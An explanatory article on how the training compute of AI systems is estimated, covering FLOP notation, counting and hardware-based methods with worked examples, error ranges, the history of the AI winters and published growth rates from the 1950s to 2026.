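# Training compute in the history of AI, and what it leaves out

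## What are training compute and the AI winters?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while an AI model learns. Researchers have estimated it for systems dating back to the 1950s, and these estimates form one of the few numerical series that cover nearly the whole history of AI. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in the field. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s.

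### Operations, rates and totals

Training a modern AI model consists mostly of adding and multiplying floating-point numbers. Floating point is the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part, using a string of digits and an exponent. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A chip that runs at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for a full day performs 8.64 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, and ten such chips reach the same total in 2.4 hours. Training compute is a total, so it does not depend on how many machines did the work or how long they took.

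The notation in the literature can be confusing because similar abbreviations stand for totals and rates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses "FLOPs" for a total number of operations. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, uses "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second and gives totals in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a well-known contest in 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, or 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

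### Learning, running and search

A learned system gets some of its behaviour from fitting to data or experience. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The operations the finished model performs each time someone uses it are its run-time compute, also called inference compute.

Training a system and running it make different demands on hardware. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) gives the example of a vision system on a phone, where energy use matters a good deal when the system runs but may hardly matter while it trains in a data centre. According to OpenAI, running neural networks still took more computing than training them in 2018. A chart of training compute therefore leaves out much of the computing that AI uses, even for systems that learn.

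Training compute measures nothing about systems that do not learn. For example, two simple chess programs might both score a position by multiplying each of three features (the balance of pieces, the number of available moves and the safety of the king) by a weight and adding the results, which takes five operations.

The learning program gets its weights from examples instead of from the programmer, who supplies 10,000 positions from finished games and the winner of each game. For each position, the program computes a score, compares it with the result of the game and shifts the three weights slightly in the direction that would have made the score more accurate. This takes roughly a dozen operations per position, or about 120,000 in total, which is the program's training compute. To choose a move, the program scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score.

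The searching program uses no training compute, because the programmer sets its weights by hand. To choose a move, it generates every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on, then scores the final positions and works back to the move that leaves it best off against good replies. Choosing an action by generating and comparing many possible continuations while the program runs is called search. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead two moves by each side produces 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, positions. Scoring them takes about four million operations for a single move, more than thirty times what the learning program used for all its training. Looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the work by 900.

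Many programs use both training and search. AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind introduced in 2015, combined trained neural networks with a search through possible moves. Only the training counts towards its training compute. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mainly on search.

Two conventions narrow the measure further. Developers often train a system several times to find good settings, but papers seldom report those trial runs, so Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, includes only models that have a learning component and have been trained.

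### Why analysts count training compute

Amodei and Hernandez named three factors behind progress in AI: better algorithms, more data and more computing. They wrote that the first two are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". There is no agreed unit for measuring better ideas, but researchers can compare a network from 1960 with one from 2020 by counting the operations used to train each.

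OpenAI also had to decide which computing to count. It considered the speed of a single chip and the capacity of the largest data centre, but chose the compute used to train a single model, which it thought most likely to track how powerful the best models are. A large data centre does not by itself make a large model possible, because hardware and algorithms both limit how many chips can usefully work on one training run.

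The other reason for the choice is that training compute tends to rise with performance. Sevilla and colleagues cite several studies of this relationship and call compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress in machine learning. More compute usually gives better results when the kind of model and the kind of task stay the same, but the relationship can fail badly across different methods. In OpenAI's figures, for example, Amodei and Hernandez put the production version of Google's 2016 translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reported translation results that took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. That is nearly nine hundred times less compute for the more consequential work. A system's position on the chart therefore indicates how much computing went into it, but is weak evidence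 of how much it mattered.

### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

On an ordinary chart, any series that grows a billionfold looks like a flat line with a spike at the end. Analysts therefore plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. The main chart by Sevilla and colleagues covers more than twenty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

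On such a chart, steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, faster growth as a steeper line, and a pause in growth as a flat stretch. The scale also makes changes that would feel large at the time look small. If the compute of a typical system fell by half, its point would drop by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is barely visible on an axis of that length.

The slope of the line, in orders of magnitude per year, converts directly into a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If compute grows by *s* orders of magnitude a year, then after *T* years it has grown by a factor of 10<sup>*sT*</sup>. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives *T* = log<sub>10</sub>2 ÷ *s*, or 0.301 ÷ *s* years. In months:

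**doubling time = 3.61 ÷ slope in orders of magnitude per year**

A slope of 1 means tenfold growth a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. Doubling every two years, the pace people commonly associate with Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip), is a slope of 0.15, or tenfold growth about every six and a half years.

Rounding distorts small published slopes. For systems before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2 and a doubling time of 21.3 months, but a slope of exactly 0.2 would mean a doubling time of 18 months. A doubling time of 21.3 months implies a slope of 0.17, which rounds to 0.2, so the doubling time is the better figure to quote.

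### The two AI winters

The name "AI winter" dates from the boom between the two winters. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published version of a panel discussion from the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the discussion by describing a worst case in which military projects fail, start-ups close, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, but thought the scenario unlikely. Writers later applied the term to the 1970s as well, and the two winters are now commonly dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

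The usual account of the first winter begins with promises. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* presents this prediction alongside the loss of government money soon afterwards. There was also a technical obstacle, the same one that makes the searching chess program need so much computation. Most AI programs of the period searched through possible sequences of steps, and realistic problems had too many sequences for any computer to search.

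Funders lost patience at different times. American support for machine translation dried up after a critical report in 1966 from ALPAC, a government advisory committee. Britain's research council withdrew support for AI after a hostile survey of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, provided most of the money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces DARPA's change in policy to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which restricted the military to research of direct use to it. DARPA moved funds out of robotics and asked for interim reports and tangible results. But its AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, the three largest centres, did not "diminish much".

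That last finding fits poorly with a general collapse, and the historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was one. In his 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, he notes that SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, supposedly the worst years. Haigh suggests that a few famous laboratories suffered and that their members went on to write the memoirs. Membership measures interest rather than money, so the figures cannot rule out a funding squeeze, but they make it hard to say that the field shrank in the 1970s.

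Nobody in this literature disputes the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules based on interviews with specialists. The best-known example, XCON, configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, which claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. Start-ups sold expert-system software and expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

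Expert systems disappointed their buyers. They gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems (Haigh, 2024, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM). Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance numerical computing. Public discussion of AI also faded, and by 2010 the term appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak.

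The dates of this winter depend on what one counts. The National Research Council reproduces figures for federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, that rise from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, so federal funding was still growing in what is usually considered the winter's first full year. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s. Haigh says it lasted two decades but may have been largely Anglo-American, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

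Even with the first winter in doubt, there is good evidence of a long slump after the late 1980s, and general histories of AI tend to be organised around these cycles. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended its chart of training compute back to 1959, far enough to cover both periods, and reported that the booms and busts were not visible in it. It concluded that winters and periods of excitement "had a small effect on compute used to train ...".

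## How is the compute of a training run estimated, and how reliable are the old figures?

Most points on charts of training compute are estimates that analysts worked out afterwards from published papers, because many developers never state how many operations a training run took. Epoch AI's database has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%, according to *Records*, the guide to the database. Analysts mainly either count the operations that the model's design requires or work back from the machines used and how long they ran.

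### Counting the operations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight. To process an example, the network multiplies the value passing along each connection by the connection's weight and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per connection, so a forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output, takes about twice as many operations as the network has connections.

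Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) splits this work into two calculations for each layer of the network. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculations. Each costs about as much as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, and the two together cost three times as much. This gives the general formula:

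**training compute ≈ 3 × operations in a forward pass × examples × passes over the data**

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, nearly every parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The forward pass then takes two operations per parameter per token, and the formula becomes:

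**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on one pass through 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The shortcut formula overestimates compute when many parameters aren't used in arithmetic. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. But about 62 million of those parameters are in lookup tables that store the numbers representing each token. Without them the formula gives 6.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, close to the 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> that Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gets by counting layer by layer.

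### Working back from the hardware

When a paper describes the machines better than the model, analysts use a different product:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and 17% for ordinary processors. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% in its own tests on single GPUs, and considers 30–50% typical for large runs spread over many chips. Its database has a utilisation figure of this kind for only 63 models, so most hardware-based estimates include a guess at utilisation.

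The peak speed can also be uncertain, because a chip works faster on numbers stored with fewer digits. The hardware in papers from 2018 had an average peak of 9.4 trillion operations per second for 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion for 16-bit numbers. Papers often leave out the number format. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students whether they optimised their training runs, and most said roughly that they just start the run and wait. It therefore suggests assuming the software's default settings, except for large models from companies, which have engineers to tune the runs. If a paper does not name the chip, Epoch AI uses the average speed for that year.

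With this many assumptions in the hardware method, Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a paper gives enough detail.

### AlexNet by both methods

OpenAI worked out the figure for AlexNet in both ways. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and a forward pass took about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Counting gives:

1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10<sup>9</sup> multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

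OpenAI's own result is slightly lower, 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>, probably because it rounded the inputs for publication. Dividing by 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> converts this to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

For the hardware method, the AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s:

2 chips × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

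That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Both results round to 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, but the close match is partly luck, because assuming 25% utilisation would have given 3.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> and assuming 50% would have given 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

OpenAI's other comparisons also agree fairly well. For VGG, a 2014 image-recognition network, it got 0.098 petaflop/s-days by counting and 0.12 from the hardware. For Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, the figures were 0.30 and 0.25, but OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 50%. Its usual 33% would have given 0.16, about half the counted figure. OpenAI changed its usual assumption when it had specific information about a run, so 50% may well be right. In Epoch AI's check on a few models, the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

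### A digit-reading network from 1989

Few early systems are documented well enough for this kind of calculation. One that is, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, is the network Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read zip code digits on American mail.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 98,442 | Given in the paper |
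| Operations in a forward pass | 196,884 | Two per connection |
| Operations per training example | 590,652 | Assumes the backward pass costs twice the forward pass |
| Training examples | 9,840 | 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits |
| Passes over the data | 30 | Given in the paper |
| **Training compute** | **1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP** | 590,652 × 9,840 × 30 |

Epoch AI lists almost the same figure, 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>. AlexNet used nearly three million times as much.

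The calculation has to use the number of connections in this network because many of them share a weight. The network has only 2,578 independent parameters, so the language-model formula, with digits in place of tokens, would give 4.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 38.

The factor of three is only approximate here. The first layer has 59,904 of the connections, about 61%, and since no layer comes before it, there is no need to calculate how the error depends on its inputs. Training that layer therefore takes twice as much compute as its forward pass instead of three times, which lowers the total to about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>. But Le Cun and colleagues used a more elaborate "second-order" version of the training procedure, which needs extra operations, and they do not report how many.

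The hardware method is much less precise for this run. Training and testing took about three days on a SPARCstation 1, a workstation that the Centre for Computing History's *Sun SPARCstation 1* page describes as having a 20 MHz processor and a separate floating-point chip. We can't tell from the clock speed alone how many floating-point operations the machine could do per second. If it did one per clock cycle, three days at OpenAI's 17% utilisation would give 8.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, five times the counted figure. If it did one every ten cycles, the estimate would be half the counted figure.

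The estimates for a closely related network disagree far more. Le Cun's group made the network above by pruning an earlier one, also described in 1989. Karpathy recreated that earlier network in a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets*, and gives about 64,000 multiply-adds per image and 167,693 image presentations during training. Counting from these figures gives about 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP, but Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, 23 times as much.

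The higher figure looks wrong. This network also trained for three days on a Sun workstation, an older model than the SPARCstation 1. To reach Epoch AI's total, the older machine would have had to average nearly six million operations per second, almost nine times the rate that the count implies for the SPARCstation 1.

### What the total includes

Analysts count only the final training run, so the 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for the digit network leaves out the training of the network that Le Cun's group pruned to make it. One reason Epoch AI gives for this rule is that reproducing the result requires only the final run.

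The rule can produce odd results. In Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, a program trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all of them and got 22 petaflop/s-days, since the search was the method the paper presented. If researchers had tried those designs by hand, only the last network would have counted. Leaving out trial runs doesn't distort long-term trends as long as they always take about the same multiple of the final run's compute, because every estimate is then too low by about the same factor. Papers report too little about trial runs to check whether this is the case.

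Some early AI systems also didn't use floating-point arithmetic. When an old system worked with whole numbers, Epoch AI counts its integer operations instead. The oldest entry in its table is Theseus, a mechanical mouse from 1950 that learned its way through a maze, with a training compute of 40 operations. Telephone relays controlled the mouse and did no floating-point arithmetic. This convention allows the series to start in 1950, but a "FLOP" in the earliest entries is only loosely equivalent to a floating-point operation.

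Epoch AI makes no correction for numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one even though hardware can do it faster. Part of the recent growth therefore comes from doing more operations at lower precision. Based on average hardware speeds for 2018, the switch to 16 bits could account for about one of the more than twenty orders of magnitude that the chart covers.

A simpler source of error is how multiply-adds are counted. Epoch AI counts each one as two operations, as chip makers do when they advertise speeds, but some papers and software tools count it as one. Anyone who copies a figure from one of these sources without checking will be off by a factor of two.

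### How large the errors are

OpenAI aimed to estimate compute to within a factor of 2 or 3 for systems after 2012. For older systems it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because early computers varied widely and many papers left out hardware details.

Sevilla and colleagues are more optimistic and expect most of their estimates to be within a factor of about two. To calculate the uncertainty of their trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, a range they took from the few models for which they could use both methods. Those models are the well-documented ones, so a factor of two is probably too narrow for systems from the 1960s and 1970s.

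Epoch AI gives each entry a grade, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The examples in the table come from Our World in Data's page *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database.

| Grade | Range | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | A technical paper gives the number of chips and the days of training |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | A detailed leak, or an engineer's remarks on a podcast |
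| Speculative | Factor of about 31 either way | The compute of other models with similar abilities |

Estimates in the lowest grade, "speculative", have a very wide range of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and grades the figure speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The range runs from about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, nearly a thousandfold.

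Differences between published figures give another indication of the error. A list that Visual Capitalist took from the 2022 study gives 81 billion FLOP for NetTalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, but Epoch AI now lists 28 billion. For the Neocognitron, a 1980 vision network, the figure has risen from 228 million to 270 million. Figures for more recent systems differ too. OpenAI estimated the 2014 translation network Seq2Seq at 7.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP by counting operations and 8.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> from the hardware, but Epoch AI lists 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, about seven times as much.

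An estimate can also look more exact than it is. OpenAI said only that training GANs, a 2014 method for generating images, took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, or 5.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's table lists exactly that figure, but as an ordinary estimate.

An error of a factor of ten is small compared with the growth in compute since 1950, but large over shorter periods. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, so a factor of ten equaled almost six years of growth, about as long as either AI winter. We can therefore learn very little about what happened in a particular decade from one old data point.

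### Recent models with undisclosed compute

Developers of many recent commercial models disclose neither the model's design nor the hardware used to train it. If the cost of training is known, analysts can estimate how much computing that money would have bought. Otherwise, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

To estimate the training compute of a model when it hasn't been disclosed, Epoch AI starts with models whose compute and benchmark scores are both known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how the score rises with compute, then uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the undisclosed model's score. Repeating this across many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and Epoch AI holds back some of the scores to check that the results stay reasonable. It also takes into account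 anything it knows about the developer's hardware.

The method assumes that the model whose compute is undisclosed turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the known models did. To make this assumption more plausible for leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI compared them only with models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. The estimate will still be too high if a developer has found better algorithms than its competitors.

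Outsiders' estimates of undisclosed training compute can be wrong whatever the method. Anthropic, for example, contacted a commentator about an article and said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted the commentator's correction.

Benchmark-based estimates cannot serve as evidence of how compute affects performance, because they are calculated by assuming that relationship. Suppose that known models score 80 with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a new model with undisclosed compute also scores 80. Its compute would be estimated at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would place it on the existing curve even if the developer used a tenth as much. Adding many such points would make the relationship look stronger without providing new evidence. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving these estimates out of such analyses, and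 it labels the method behind each figure in its database so that users can filter them out.

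## How fast has training compute grown since the 1950s?

The training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months. This growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Before about 2010, the training compute of prominent AI systems doubled only every 20 months or so. Published doubling times for the years since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mainly because analysts counted different systems over different periods.

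### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI tracks the training compute of the five largest language models at each point in time, which has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute.

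Training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown a little more slowly. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that it had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3, which held the record for language models in May 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Compute grew 3.6-fold a year between those two models, noticeably less than fivefold, probably because GPT-3 was well ahead of the other large language models of 2020. A trend line through the top five models therefore starts lower and climbs more steeply.

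The trend is least certain in recent years. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models.

Anthropic disclosed a little of the missing information in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The 10<sup>26</sup> limit covers both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified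 this in a post that backslashN relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. The limit is therefore comparable with Epoch AI's figures, which include both stages.

One of the overestimates came from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, who had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nesov now thinks Anthropic probably used half as much hardware and did the arithmetic at 16-bit instead of 8-bit precision, which halves the speed of the chips. Together these changes cut the estimate to about 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a quarter of the original.

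Kaplan's statement does not affect the seven highest estimates on the chart, which are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. It does give a reason to doubt other estimates for undisclosed models, since outsiders could have made similar mistakes about them. Even if the upper end of Epoch AI's line were three times too high, growth since 2020 would still be about 4.1-fold a year instead of fivefold.

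Starting from GPT-3, growth of four- or fivefold a year would take the largest model past 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP during 2024. Some of the most capable models of 2026 used less compute than this growth rate would give for the largest model at the end of 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic had said that its future models would be "much bigger" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the correction that Willison reposted. They may well have been, but most of the 2026 models still used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, which no longer always produce the leading models.

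### The first estimates

The first widely known estimate was much higher. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Their series ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself and used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years would have increased compute about sixfold over the same period.

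Training compute grew so quickly partly because laboratories began using more chips at once. According to OpenAI, most projects from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, because few laboratories had the software and equipment to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 the large projects used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and specialised chips let researchers divide the work much further. Some of this growth could happen only once. A laboratory that moves from two chips to a hundred multiplies its compute by fifty without waiting for faster chips, but it can't keep growing at that pace unless its budget grows as quickly.

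In 2019 four other OpenAI researchers added ten older papers to the analysis, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network, which they dated to 1959. They found that training compute doubled about every two years from then until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. Ten papers is a small sample for 53 years, and the addendum's remark about AI winters depends on it.

In a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI described it. As Sevilla and colleagues summarise the argument, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. They list Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years for 2018–2020. The two models alone imply even slower growth, with compute doubling every four and a half years.

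These results are compatible because both include AlphaGo Zero, which used an extraordinary amount of compute for 2017. It comes at the end of OpenAI's period, where it makes growth look faster, and at the beginning of Lyzhov's comparison, where it makes growth look slower.

### The 2022 study and its three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, several times as many as anyone before them, and divided the history of training compute into three eras. They call the years before 2010 the Pre Deep Learning Era. In the second era, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became popular and compute grew much faster. They date the third, the Large-Scale Era, from late 2015, when companies started to train a few systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than other systems of the time. The first of these was AlphaGo. The other systems, which they call regular-scale,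 continued on the earlier trend.

The growth rates come from fitting straight lines to the logarithm of compute. Each fit was repeated 1,000 times on random resamples of the data to get 95% intervals.

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months | 4.3× |
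| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months | 2.3× |

The change around 2010 is by far the clearest result, because the intervals before and after it are far from overlapping. The growth rate for large-scale models is much less certain, and Sevilla and colleagues write that its apparent slowness may be noise.

The same paper gives two other doubling times for the years before 2010. The abstract says "roughly every 20 months", which is a fair rounding of 21.3 but is closer to 19.6, the result of extending the period to 2011, which adds seven systems. The conclusion says 18 months, which matches none of the fits and probably comes from converting the rounded slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

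The middle row has a smaller inconsistency. Its 72 systems and 5.7-month doubling time match the paper's separate fit starting in 2012. The fit starting in 2010 has 77 regular-scale systems and a doubling time of 5.6 months, so the difference hardly matters.

The choice of 2010 is debatable. Many accounts date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet's contest win in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues point out that researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, that networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and that speech-recognition groups turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. They also found no sudden jump in compute that would settle the date.

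### How the choice of systems changes the rate

The result barely changes if the start of the fast trend moves between 2010 and 2012, but it changes a good deal if the later data is split in the wrong place. Sevilla and colleagues split the period at the end of 2017, when DeepMind introduced the game-playing system AlphaZero, to compare their results with OpenAI's.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Fitted line, start to end |
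|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012–December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| December 2017–February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| September 2012–February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |

The first row covers twice as many systems as OpenAI did and gives a doubling time close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so OpenAI measured its own period fairly well. Both halves show faster growth than the whole because there is a drop between their trend lines. The first line ends at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and the second starts twenty times lower. The Go programs pull up the end of the first line, while the second period begins with many ordinary systems. A single line fitted to all the data has to span this drop, so it rises more slowly.

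The line between regular-scale and large-scale systems is harder to defend. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out by eye the systems whose compute seemed unusually high, then looked for a rule that would select them automatically. Their rule classes a system as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from around the same time.

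A rule like this would produce a high group from almost any data. If the logarithms of training compute followed a single bell curve, about 22% of systems would be above the cutoff. The paper classes 19 of 79 systems (24%) from 2016–2022 as large-scale. The size of the group is therefore not evidence that large-scale systems are a separate population.

Better evidence for two groups is that training compute for regular-scale systems grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2016, doubling every 5.3 months and then every 5.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the division into two groups, and they also offer a simpler reading with a single trend, in which compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards.

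The choice matters most for readers interested in the largest models. From 2016 to 2022, training compute doubled every 6.7 months across all 79 systems, but every 10.7 months across the 19 large-scale ones. The main table includes only 16 large-scale systems and gives a doubling time of 9.9 months, so adding or removing a few systems can change the estimate by almost a month.

Another way to study the largest models is to count only those that set a new record for compute. This avoids having to choose a cutoff for what counts as large, but it leaves very few data points, and a single very large project can dominate the trend. The choice of method makes little difference before 2010, when the record, set by ten successive models, doubled every 19.9 months. From 2016 to 2022, the result depends on whether AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another Go program from 2017, are included. The record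 doubled every 7.5 months without them, while the paper's figure with them is 8.5 months in its table and a year in its text. Leaving them out increases the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later models that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero then count as records.

Separating the data by field changes the rate less. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6.0 months for vision systems. The estimate for the 13 game-playing systems is 4.5 months, but they show no usable trend because the interval runs from a negative doubling time, which would mean that compute was shrinking, to 35.5 months.

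### The 2024 update and the AlphaGo exclusion

By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It also redefined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest at its release, which avoids the earlier study's arbitrary line. It found similar growth rates with other cut-offs, from the top one to the top twenty.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
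|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | After 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | After 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 3.7 months |
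| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 5.2 months |

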